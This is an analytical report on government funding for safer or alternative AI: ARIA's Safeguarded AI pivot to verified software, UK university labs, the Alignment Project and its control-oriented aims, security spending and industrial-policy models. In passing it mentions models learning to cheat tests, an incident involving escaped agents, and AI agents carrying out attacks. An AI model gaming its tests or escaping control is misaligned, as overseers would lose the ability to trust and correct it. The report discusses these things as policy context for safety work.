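| Tools for writing models, specifications and proofs | Nobody can state formally what "safe" means in the real world | At least £17.7m | It continues, with more money |
| Machine learning | An AI that provably meets such a specification could not compete economically | £18m, plus £1m for planning | ARIA cancelled the £18m grant |
| Applications | Nobody would use it, because ordinary AI would be good enough | £5.4m, then over £8m | The second phase never opened, and cybersecurity took its place |

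The figure for tools adds the £3.5 million offered for theory (ARIA, 2024) to the £14.2 million for software (Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA*, 2025). The theory money went to 22 projects, many of them in branches of mathematics that few AI researchers know. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, these projects are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems would write the models and proofs.

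Dalrymple also hoped the programme would make governments more willing to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees, at least until the world had built defences against AI that escapes human control. He estimated that people then expected the necessary research to take 30 years and the guaranteed systems to earn only 3% of what unrestricted AI could. On those terms, no country would want the agreement even if all the others kept to it. A successful programme might change those expectations to 13 years and 6%. Each country would then do best by joining the agreement as long as the others did too, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt.

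These numbers are assumptions in a simplified model. Dalrymple put the requirements at less than 15 years and more than 5%, so even a programme that worked as he hoped would only just have met them.

### £18 million for an organisation that did not exist

The machine-learning grant was to go to a single non-profit organisation, probably a new one. In August 2024, ARIA was looking for people to set up the organisation (ARIA, 2024). In April 2025, it offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to spend three and a half months on a full proposal, and in June it opened the competition for the £18 million grant.

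ARIA barred companies and universities from running the work directly, because it didn't expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. It worried that the technology, if it succeeded, would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Under the June 2025 call, applicants could therefore write up to 40 pages on how they would run the organisation and only ten on the research. They also had to find at least £3.6 million from other funders, and ARIA reserved the right to reject every applicant.

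Both calls invited people to develop an "alternative" path for research toward safe and transformative AI. But under the April 2025 call, the work would build mainly on mainstream models. The organisation would copy a leading model and train the copies for different jobs, such as describing the world in formal language, checking plans for safety, and producing controllers that other programs could verify. The plan was an alternative in how AI would reach its users. Companies would go on building the most powerful systems, but the public would get only narrower products with proofs attached. The technical approach stayed close to degree 2.

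Borrowing made financial sense because £18 million could not have paid for a rival to the leading models. But it also exposed the organisation to the unusual risk that the next mainstream model might be able to do its job without any special training. ARIA seems to have anticipated this, since it asked applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do and to predict how much their results would improve over two years, after allowing for general progress in AI.

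### ARIA changes course

Applications were due on 1 October 2025, and ARIA planned to announce the winner in December, but it stopped the competition instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop. When he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" and the chief executive quickly agreed.

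In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of physical applications, in which two to four teams would have built working products for settings such as power grids. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) had reported nine teams in the first phase, and ARIA let them finish. ARIA's further reason for dropping the second phase was that the programme rested on an assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, so a gatekeeper could become the normal way to use it. Companies were instead selling general access to ever more capable models.

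The Oxford grid project is an example of what was lost. Teams wrote test problems and specifications by hand in the first phase, and would have used the programme's new tools on them only in the second. PSAL Oxford lists two main results from 2026: a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits, and a way for AI data centres to help stabilise the grid by adjusting how much power their chips draw. Both may be useful, but PSAL Oxford does not mention a controller with a checked proof in describing either one. The grid example therefore remains a plan, and nobody knows whether it would work.

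Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. Ammann's new thesis of May 2026 gives two reasons for the changes. AI had progressed faster than expected, so she moved the £18 million to the tools. She also thought countries were less likely to agree in time to put gatekeepers around powerful AI, so the programme would concentrate on "societal resilience", which largely means making important systems hard to attack, whatever AI the attackers have.

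Faster AI progress made part of the plan unnecessary because other people would do the work. But fading hopes of agreement removed much of the plan's purpose, and models can't restore that, however good they become at writing proofs.

### Tools for AI agents, and software that resists attack

The tools are now meant mainly for AI agents. Existing proof software assumes a person working through one file at a time, but Ammann wants a shared database that thousands of agents can use at once. It would accept a new theorem only with a valid proof, so later agents could build on earlier results without rechecking them. Other tools would help people review the models and specifications, which they still have to understand for themselves. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the relational database, the 1970 idea behind most of the world's business records, which would be very hard to match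 before the programme ends in 2027.

ARIA opened a £20 million call for verified security software, more than twice what it had planned for the second phase of physical applications. Ammann intends to fund three to six "blue teams", at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and an independent "red team" that tries to break what they build. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams spend six weeks writing and verifying a component, the red team spends one week attacking it, and the last week is for studying the results and choosing a harder target.

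One suggested target is SSH, which administrators normally use to log in to remote computers. A single mistake in SSH software can give attackers control of huge numbers of machines. A team would write the part that handles messages from unknown senders and prove that no sequence of bytes can make it misuse memory or let in an unauthorized user. Because the attacker can only send data, the threat is much easier to describe in full than the hazards of a power grid.

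Even with proofs, many attacks would still be possible. ARIA estimates that attacks on software alone, without tricks such as phishing emails or compromised suppliers, account for 30% to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. But these software-only attacks are becoming much easier. According to the call, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security holes in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December 2026, OpenAI's models had beaten the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built for testing hacking ability.

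The new work has started slowly. ARIA planned to choose the first teams by the end of July 2026 and start work on 1 September, but in early December it was still promising on its funding page to announce them "in the coming months". The call remained open for further blue teams. Projects must end by November 2027, so a team has time for at most eight cycles if it began in September, and five if it begins in January 2027.

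### Did the incumbent outrun the programme?

On one reading, large neural networks improved so fast that they overtook the alternative before ARIA could spend the money. Dalrymple's own explanation supports this. Before his planned two years of specialised research began, he expected ordinary commercial progress to make much of it redundant. Later events suggest he was right. ARIA's cybersecurity call cites a 2025 benchmark in which off-the-shelf language models had to write programs and prove them correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but on only 27% in Lean, which leaves more of it to the user. About a year later, Claude produced proofs about widely used software libraries. An organisation that spent 2026 training copies of an older model to write proofs would probably have been behind by the autumn.

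ARIA's choice of a new subject also suggests a retreat. It deliberately left verified software out of its August 2024 call for applications because its mission is to change people's view of what is possible or valuable, and it said the AI community already saw verified software as both. In 2026 verified software became the programme's main application. ARIA also looks for work that is unlikely to happen without it, and Anthropic's proofs show that a private company will do at least some of this work. The risk of crowding out private work is therefore higher than it was for power grids, where ARIA's documents show no comparable private effort.

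On the other reading, ARIA adapted well. Better general models make proofs easier to produce, so they help the programme's remaining parts instead of competing with them. ARIA had spent no more than about £1 million on preparing for the cancelled grant. Japan's Fifth Generation project kept to its own processors for a decade while general-purpose machines caught up. ARIA noticed a similar problem within about 18 months, and it could cancel the grant because, unlike a company, it had no product to protect.

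The tools may also influence the leading approach to AI. ARIA plans to release them free of charge, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to use them for training. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat on them, whereas a proof has to cover every case. If companies trained their models with proofs, the models would get better at writing checkable software. A small public programme would then have changed what commercial systems are good at, but it would also have strengthened the leading approach. That is probably worth it for software security, though it does little to make the models themselves more inspectable.

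The return to verified software can also be defended. ARIA excluded it when proofs still needed years of expert work, and in 2026 it is still unclear how large and complicated verified systems can become. Private companies may not try to find out for the dull parts of national infrastructure. Proving that a whole login system never admits the wrong person is more ambitious than Anthropic's proofs that libraries won't crash, and the benefit would be spread over millions of users who don't pay for the software.

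The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different parts of the programme. ARIA seems to have made a sensible decision as a funder of formal verification, given the information it had, but the programme has largely abandoned its attempt to give the world another way to deploy powerful AI. Ammann still hopes to return to power grids and medical devices as the tools improve, but the plan no longer centres on an agreement to make gatekeepers the normal route for advanced AI. £59 million was never likely to secure such an agreement, however the technology developed.

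### What to look for by the end of 2027

ARIA's own measures of success are now fairly modest. Ammann wants convincing demonstrations on important systems and a set of tools that made them possible, and expects the most important uses to come after the programme ends. The original plan was more ambitious. ARIA expected application teams to deliver products or real pilot projects by the end of 2027, and hoped that by 2028 an operator, perhaps of a grid, would be using one in its daily work.

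A verified component that survives repeated attacks would be encouraging but limited evidence, because HACMS had already shown that verified software can resist determined attackers. The red team also gets only a week per cycle, although it can watch the blue teams' work throughout. Adoption would be better evidence, for example if a water company or cloud provider replaced its existing login software with a verified version and kept using it.

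The most informative test would be for ARIA to give the same commercial model the same task twice, once with the programme's tools and once with the best existing proof software. If the new tools let the model verify much larger systems, or let people find mistakes in specifications much sooner, the decision to move the £18 million would look very good. If they made no difference, most of the credit for any verified software would belong to the companies that built the model. The same would be true if AI companies verified similar components on their own before ARIA's teams finished.

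It would also count in ARIA's favour if outsiders used the tools after the funding ends. The programme could fail on this measure even if the tools are excellent, because someone has to maintain free software. The cancelled non-profit was supposed to take over maintenance in 2027, and in May 2026 Ammann said it was still unresolved who would do it instead.

These results would revive the original idea only if they involved a physical system. The gatekeeper would be worth reconsidering if a team used the tools to put an AI controller in charge of even a small part of a real grid, with a proof that an independent engineer accepted and better performance than the current method. Ammann has left open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027. Without one, such a result looks unlikely before the programme ends.

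## What are governments funding now, and is it enough to matter?

Safeguarded AI accounts for a small part of what governments spend on AI. Most of the public money announced in 2026 pays for using AI, defending against its misuse or buying chips. Much less pays for research into how to build AI systems. The programmes most open to methods beyond today's aim mainly to make AI cheaper and less dependent on large technology companies.

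### Two laboratories looking for a different kind of AI

In June 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, announced two university laboratories that will share up to £60 million. David Barber of University College London leads SOFAIR, which will explore new architectures and develop open-source models that run on widely available hardware. Jakob Foerster of the University of Oxford leads BOLD, which will work on new learning algorithms, human-centred AI and robots. According to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*, the funding covers six years and comes with access to computing worth tens of millions of pounds.

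Both directors think AI research relies too heavily on one approach. Barber says current systems often use similar architectures and many still give inaccurate answers. Foerster argues that Britain can't outspend the largest companies on data and computing, so it should look for new paradigms for learning. Ntumba writes in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD* that BOLD's researchers at Imperial College London hope to create tools that go beyond large language models.

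These laboratories come closer to degree 3 than anything else in current British funding. Much of their work will probably be degree 2, because a network trained with a new algorithm is still a trained network. But much of what the leading companies have built would be of little use to a system that learned well without a data centre.

Neither laboratory lists inspection or verification among its main aims. The government wants AI that is cheaper to run, more dependable and easier to adopt, and Foerster adds that it should be "better aligned with human needs". Publishing the models helps outsiders study them, but being able to download a model's weights, as anyone can with Llama, is not enough to explain its answers.

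A new paradigm could be harder to oversee than the present one. If a system keeps learning after its release, earlier tests are a less reliable guide to its behaviour. If it also runs on ordinary computers, nobody can withdraw it by switching off a data centre. A government can therefore fund a change of direction without making AI any safer, though that is no reason to stop the research.

UKRI could inexpensively add a safety goal through the assessment it has planned for autumn 2026. It is giving each laboratory about £8 million at first, and the remaining £44 million or so depends on that assessment. Because the assessment comes only a few months after the launch, assessors can judge only staff and plans, but they could still ask each laboratory to measure how easily people can examine its new systems compared with a transformer of similar ability.

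Beijing's city government supports a laboratory with similar ambitions, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Its founder, Zhu Song-Chun, doubts that large language models will lead to general intelligence and wants systems that learn a great deal from little data. The main goal there, too, is more capable AI.

### Sixty grants for alignment research

Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests leading models, runs a programme with a clearer safety purpose. Its Alignment Project funds research on two problems set out in the institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

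The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60 of them from a total of about £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. The three projects it describes in detail differ a lot in how far they would change AI.

LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, is building one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The training is meant to minimise the checker's tendency to pursue goals. Another part of the system records where web data came from and how far to trust it, which should help the model separate facts from opinions. This is degree 2 work on what was only a research plan in 2025. The largest grants were £1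 million, which is enough to test such components but far too little to build a rival to a leading model.

At Stanford University, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Many different sets of weights can fit the same data, and it is hard to predict which set today's optimisers will produce. Their method follows a known probability distribution, so researchers might be able to predict the result and steer training toward safer solutions. This project is also degree 2. The team will also test whether a related change to the transformer's attention mechanism makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, every company that trains transformers could use it, and the grant might help the incumbent approach at least as much as it helps safety.

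The third team, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, studies the rules and incentives around AI systems. One of its subjects is what a system should remember or deliberately forget about its users. The results could apply to almost any kind of AI, so the project has little influence on which methods succeed.

Other governments have joined the project instead of running their own. Australia's industry department contributes, and Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reports that Canada is paying for four of its own researchers through CIFAR. For a country with a modest budget, joining is a sensible way to avoid duplicating the search for good proposals. But if most governments rely on the same panel, researchers whose proposals it rejects have fewer other funders to turn to, as they did when ARPA dominated American AI funding.

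The project also shows how quickly public support can lapse. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher deciding whether to spend ten years on an unusual method needs to know that funding will still be available in the fourth year.

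### Most of the October package goes to security

The British government announced much larger sums in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four security items:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure
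- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", which will use AI agents to improve the country's defences.

These add up to £415 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counts another £206 million for things like investment in British AI companies, a chip-design academy and local partnerships. It notes that the government never presented the resulting £621 million as an official total.

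Only the AI Security Institute's share has much to do with making AI systems themselves safer. It funds testing, research and technical standards. Britain's AI minister said in a speech that the institute has more than a hundred technical experts (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Their work is mostly degree 1. Japan, Singapore and the European Union also have public bodies that test AI systems or develop ways of testing them. Canada set up an AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, part of which pays for outside research.

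Testing could influence which methods companies choose if a good result depended on being able to explain a model's behaviour. At present, an opaque system can do just as well as an inspectable one. The cyber and biosecurity programmes may strengthen the currently dominant methods, because they will be an important new source of demand for today's AI. They may well be worth the money, since AI agents have already carried out attacks, but a government shouldn't count them as spending on safer methods.

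The same caution applies to two other British programmes. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) funds the use of AI. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* describes a £1.1 billion plan for chips and computing, including £750 million for a supercomputer. The supercomputer will run whatever methods its users choose. Part of its budget is an advance commitment to buy £150 million of novel chips, which could matter more for AI's direction if any of those chips suit methods that run poorly on today's hardware.

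### America puts AI to work in science

The largest recent American programme is the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Department of Energy to speed up scientific research with AI. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications.

Scientists have good reason to want inspectable AI. A physicist usually wants to know why a model predicts something, and it is hard to build a theory on a prediction that nobody understands. But the programme selects projects for what AI can do for science, and a team with a deadline will normally use the most capable model it can get. Some projects may produce more checkable methods, for instance by building known physical laws into a network, though the programme's stated goals don't require this.

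Not all of the $5 billion adds to research funding. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the money comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal funding for science is set to fall in 2027. When members of Congress asked the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, he said he didn't know the details.

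American agencies have also funded more inspectable methods, but with far less money. In 2022 DARPA announced a programme on neuro-symbolic hybrids of the kind Carchidi favours. In 2023 the NSF and the charity Open Philanthropy offered $20 million for research on the safety of machine-learning systems. In 2024 the NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for a shared service that lets academics examine the internal workings of large open models. Since 2024 the government has also piloted the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers free time on public and company computers.

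Programmes like these are vulnerable when a shrinking budget also has to pay for a presidential priority such as the Genesis Mission, which will produce results that a minister or president can announce, such as a new material or a faster simulation. A method for proving things about neural networks might take 15 years to develop and then matter mainly to engineers.

A proposed rule change could make this worse or better by letting political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, choose which proposals receive federal grants. Kratsios defends the change by saying that fewer applicants now propose groundbreaking ideas, and mainstream reviewers can indeed be hard on unfashionable methods. Thousands of scientists oppose it. An appointee could fund a neglected line of research, but the next appointee could just as easily end that funding, and this kind of work needs steady support for longer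 than a political term.

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposes a more modest reform, in which agencies would move 5% to 10% of their existing AI research money to work on making AI reliable and secure. A fellowship for young researchers and a fund for small, quick grants would together cost around $40 million a year, less than 1% of the Genesis Mission's total. The priorities are better ways of evaluating models, secure hardware and the behaviour of groups of AI agents, so even this proposal would mostly make the present paradigm safer.

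### The sums beside private spending

*Fortune*'s *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to invest about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The table converts pounds at about $1.33 to the pound, the rate implied by Reuters' figures for the October package.

| Programme | What it mainly buys | Announced sum | In dollars | Degree of redirection |
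|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFAIR and BOLD | New architectures and ways of learning | Up to £60 million over six years | $80 million | 2, possibly 3 |
| Alignment Project, first round | Safety research | About £27 million, including company and charity money | $36 million | 1 and 2 in the published examples |
| AI Security Institute, October addition | Testing, research and standards | £120 million | $160 million | Mostly 1 |
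| British biosecurity and cyber programmes | Defence against attacks, often using AI | £295 million | $390 million | None |
| British AI Hardware Plan | Chips and computing | £1.1 billion | $1.5 billion | None directly |
| Genesis Mission | Applying AI to science | Over $5 billion | Over $5 billion | Little or none |
| Four companies' investment in 2026 | Data centres, chips and other equipment | Up to about $740 billion | Up to about $740 billion | Mostly expands the incumbent |

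The table is mostly British and covers different periods, so it can't show which country spends most, but it does show how misleading a headline total can be. The two university laboratories, which are the clearest attempt to find new methods, will receive about £10 million a year, or about 2.5% of the annual average under UKRI's four-year, £1.6 billion AI strategy. The four companies together invest £10 million roughly every ten minutes.

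### Is the ratio the right measure?

On these figures, private investment is about 55,000 times the laboratories' annual budget. That ratio is discouraging if the aim is to overtake the leading models on general ability. But nearly all the private money buys buildings, chips and electricity to serve customers and train larger versions of existing designs, so the ratio is a poor guide to how many people are working on a particular alternative or how much computing they can use.

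Modest funding can matter more when a method has very few researchers. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year, including a share of the equipment and administration, the two laboratories' £10 million would support about 65 people. Delaney and colleagues found only two company papers on safety by design, so 65 people working on it would make a real difference, even though their funding would be too small to notice in a comparison of budgets.

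Training a doctoral student seems to cost far less than drawing an established scientist into a new subject. UKRI has reserved £2 million per laboratory for at least ten doctoral students, or up to £200,000 each. At £200,000 each, £27 million would train 135 people. Most would need a job afterwards, though, and those who can't find one working on inspectable methods will easily find one at a company that trains large networks.

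Computing power is harder to get. Britain's most powerful public computer, Isambard-AI, has 5,400 advanced Nvidia chips, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. ITPro's *UK to host largest European GPU cluster* reports that Nvidia and its partners plan to have 120,000 chips in Britain by the end of 2026, and that OpenAI's Stargate project has a target of two million. Isambard-AI's chips equal less than 5% of the planned British total and about 0.3% of Stargate's target.

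Even a tenth of Isambard-AI would provide 135 times as many chips as the four an academic normally has. But the machine has many users, including start-ups that the government has invested in, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

How much this computing can achieve depends on the method. A person writing specifications for a verified login system may need very little, while sparse networks need far more. Based on OpenAI's measurements, researchers would need 400 to 4,000 chips to train a sparse network that matches an ordinary model trained on four chips in the same length of time. The upper figure is most of Isambard-AI.

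Academics have no free sparse counterpart to Llama. A government could pay to train a large sparse network and publish it, and hundreds of small groups could then work on it with the few chips they have. This would probably advance the method more than dividing the same computing among those groups, none of which could train a useful model alone. SOFAIR plans to produce open-source models, which could partly fill this gap if any of them turn out to be easier to inspect.

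A public budget can therefore be large enough to sustain research on a method, train people in it and show what it can do, but much too small to make it competitive. A programme's share of world spending on AI matters less than which of these goals it is pursuing.

### When companies share the bill

Several of these programmes combine public money with help from the companies whose methods they might challenge. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contributed. The biosecurity laboratory depends even more on companies. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) advertises up to £300 million of "government funding and company commitments", but only £100 million is public money. The rest is up to £200 million in computing, access to models and technical support from OpenAI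 and Anthropic.

A pound of model credits costs the company less than a pound of cash, since the model already exists, and the laboratory can spend it only on that company's products. Scientists who build their work around Claude or ChatGPT will also find it awkward to switch later. That may be acceptable for a biosecurity laboratory, which needs capable AI now. But in a programme to find alternatives to those models, the same credits would draw researchers toward the existing ones.

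EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that Nvidia will provide British safety research with computing worth $250 million over five years, but no grants. BOLD and SOFAIR will take part. The subjects include the safety of AI agents and the security of open models, and trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) says that testing agents will be one of the main uses of the computing.

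The pledge averages $50 million a year, nearly four times the state's annual grant to the two laboratories, although the laboratories will have to share it with others. Assuming a price of $3 per chip per hour, that would keep about 1,900 chips running all year. This is a lot of computing for university researchers, and much of the work they do with it will be useful. Escaped agents caused a serious incident in July, and few universities could otherwise afford to study hundreds of agents at once.

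But even if Nvidia never interferes, the pledge rewards the two laboratories for studying the kind of AI they were set up to look beyond. A young researcher at BOLD can use plenty of free chips to test agents built on existing models and have a paper within months. A colleague developing a new way of learning may need years before there is anything worth running on a large computer. If the new method works best on another kind of processor, the free chips will be of no use to it.

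The computing that the state provides gives the laboratories some protection, because they can use it for work that doesn't interest Nvidia. UKRI could go further by reserving staff as well as money for new architectures, so that researchers don't gradually move to more convenient projects. The terms of Nvidia's pledge are also still open. EconoTimes reported in October that the company hadn't yet settled which British cloud companies would supply the computing or on what conditions.

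Kraprayoon's proposal for a research consortium led by DARPA and the NSF shows how much a partnership can favor the companies involved. Companies would contribute computing and access to their models. In return, they would receive early access to the results, full rights to exploit them commercially, and publicly funded researchers "working on their deployment challenges". This might well produce safer products, and companies have little reason to open their models to outsiders without some benefit. But researchers who spend their time on a company's deployment problems will not be developing a replacement for its products.

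There are still good reasons to involve companies. Without their permission, a public programme for degree 1 could inspect only weaker, open models. Mia Glaese, vice president of research at OpenAI, says that the company's support for the Alignment Project complements its internal work and that independent teams should test different approaches. The project's published examples, which include LawZero, support her to some extent. LawZero's founder thinks the industry's pursuit of AI agents is dangerous, so a company that controlled the agenda would probably not have chosen it.

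How much companies should be involved therefore depends on how far a government wants to redirect AI progress. Their involvement is nearly essential for inspecting leading models, but it is a liability when the aim is to develop rivals to those models. Britain is using largely the same partners for both kinds of work.

### How would anyone know whether the money made a difference?

Shared funding also makes it harder to judge how much extra research the public programme produced. Without it, OpenAI might still have spent its £5.6 million on outside alignment research, or it might have spent the money on its own staff or on something other than safety. If the programme persuaded OpenAI to give more to independent researchers, the state has attracted private money instead of displacing it. If OpenAI only moved money from one safety budget to another, the gain is smaller, though grants awarded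 by a public panel may still support more independent work than a company's own laboratory would.

The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes another scheme, the Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The institute is right to ask about this, but applicants are unlikely to say they would do the work anyway, and officials have little means of checking.

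The Alignment Project could provide much better evidence at almost no cost. It shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, leaving about 41 that its experts thought promising enough to develop but that received no grant. Funding those too would have cost around £18 million at the average grant. The institute could follow the funded and unfunded applicants for five years, paying most attention to proposals that scored close to the cut-off. If the unfunded applicants mostly found other money and did the same research, the programme added little. If most of them went back to improving ordinary language models, the grants changed what the recipients worked on.

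## Would purchasing, subsidies to firms or regulation work better than research grants?

Even if a grant persuades a researcher to work on an inspectable method, companies still decide whether to use the result. Grants lower the cost of research, while purchase contracts, fines and legal requirements change how much a company can earn by selling products built on that research.

CHERI, a safer processor design, worked, but chip makers and programmers were each waiting for the other to adopt it. A government order for 100,000 laptops protected by CHERI might have ended that wait, because a chip maker could have counted on the sales, whereas another research grant would not have. Start-ups have the same trouble with their first customer. *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026), by Sovereign AI, a government unit that invests in British AI companies, lists what founders need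 at this stage: a customer willing to try something new, a realistic place to test it, and a problem that matters.

Purchasing, by contrast, mostly rewards methods that already work or soon will, so it does little for one that is ten years from being a product. In the economic models of clean energy, a tax and a research subsidy work best together for a similar reason.

### What police contracts did for Chinese face recognition

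The best direct evidence that a state can steer AI comes from China, where police and other public security agencies bought large amounts of face-recognition software in the 2010s. The contracts gave firms data as well as money. For example, one police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system in 2018 that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A firm could train its software on such images, then reuse the software, or sometimes the data, in a product for shops.

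In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested whether the data led firms to produce more commercial software. They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms. China requires firms to register new software, so the team could count each firm's products. A neural network sorted the products by intended customer.

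The team compared two groups of firms that had won police contracts. Comparing winners with other firms would have been misleading, since police forces presumably choose stronger firms. About 390 firms won their first police contract in an area with many high-resolution street cameras per person, and about 530 won theirs in an area with few. Both groups gained money, prestige and official connections, but the first gained much more data. The team then compared each firm's output before and after the contract.

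Over three years, the firms with more data produced about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20% on their earlier level, and 2.9 more products for government. Working for the police therefore did not crowd out commercial work, as it might have if the same engineers had been too busy to do both.

The effect took time to appear, and after 18 months the gap was only about half a commercial product, which could be chance. The margin of error around the three-year figure runs from roughly 0.8 to 2.9. Areas with many cameras might also differ in other ways that could explain the gap, but the two groups had followed the same trend before their contracts. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues allowed for the size of the contract and the wealth of the area, or left out Beijing and Shanghai.

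Supplying the state seems to have helped firms even when they gained little data from it. Firms in areas with few cameras also released more commercial software after their first contract, about 5.8 extra products in three years. This estimate is less reliable because it depends on when firms won contracts as well as on what the contracts gave them.

The study compares face-recognition firms only with one another, so it doesn't show how many engineers left other kinds of AI. It does show that a state can strengthen a branch of AI well beyond the products it buys, but not whether the state chose a good branch. Beraja, Kao and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese authorities bought more face recognition after local unrest. In *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (2021), an earlier version of the contract study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman warned that a surveillance state's demand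 for AI may promote growth while distorting innovation, drawing resources away from other uses and infringing civil liberties.

For a government that wanted inspectable AI, the closest equivalent to this method may be sharing engineering knowledge rather than data, because more data mainly helps large trained networks. Public bodies and regulated companies hold much of the information needed for a mathematical model of a grid or a hospital device. A contract that gave a small verification firm access to this information would provide knowledge the firm could not easily buy and could reuse for private customers.

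### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

Governments can also subsidise AI companies directly, often by making computing cheaper. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* examines this with a model of a race between developers. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume that each developer buys computing and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. Two equations describe what the computing achieves:

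performance = B × (computing spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (computing spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 9 means a nine in ten chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with computing. The most important number, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable, so a high θ means a high safety tax.

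If the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely whenever θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a developer responds to lower prices by doubling both kinds of spending. Performance rises by 41%. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by 16%, which lowers a 90% chance of safety to 88%. If θ is 0.5, the same spending raises the chance of safety from 90% to about 91%.

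Nobody has a good estimate of θ for leading AI systems, so a government can't use the model to determine whether its supercomputer makes the world safer. The model does show that the answer depends on how quickly the safety problem grows, which officials rarely discuss when they announce new computing capacity.

A very large subsidy to only one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may make disaster more likely. The result for large subsidies assumes a fixed prize for winning. Real companies earn more from a better system even when they are far ahead, so a dominant company might well keep spending on performance.

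Favouring the most careful developer can also backfire. If one developer fears a disaster more than its rival does, subsidising it may lead the rival to cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to make up for this. In some versions of the model, subsidising the reckless developer works better because it then feels less pressure to race. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of input values, but did not prove them mathematically.

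The trouble in this model comes from subsidising computing that a company can use however it likes. The model also contains only one kind of AI, so it can't show whether a subsidy would favour sparse networks over ordinary ones. Jensen and colleagues suggest that future research examine discounts given in return for a promised level of safety. Such discounts would avoid much of the problem if somebody could check that the company had kept its promise.

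### Audits, fines and subsidies for everyday failures

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. These mistakes damage the agencies' reputations or lead to penalties. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce the mistakes by paying for extra safety training.

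The agencies usually invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because each wants fewer accidents than its competitors. The provider, however, may invest too little. Suppose extra training would cost it £6 million and save each of ten agencies £1 million. The industry would gain £4 million overall. But if bargaining over fees lets the provider keep only half of the savings, it would receive £5 million, less than the cost of the training, so it wouldn't do it.

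| Measure | Effect on safety investment | Effect on companies | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
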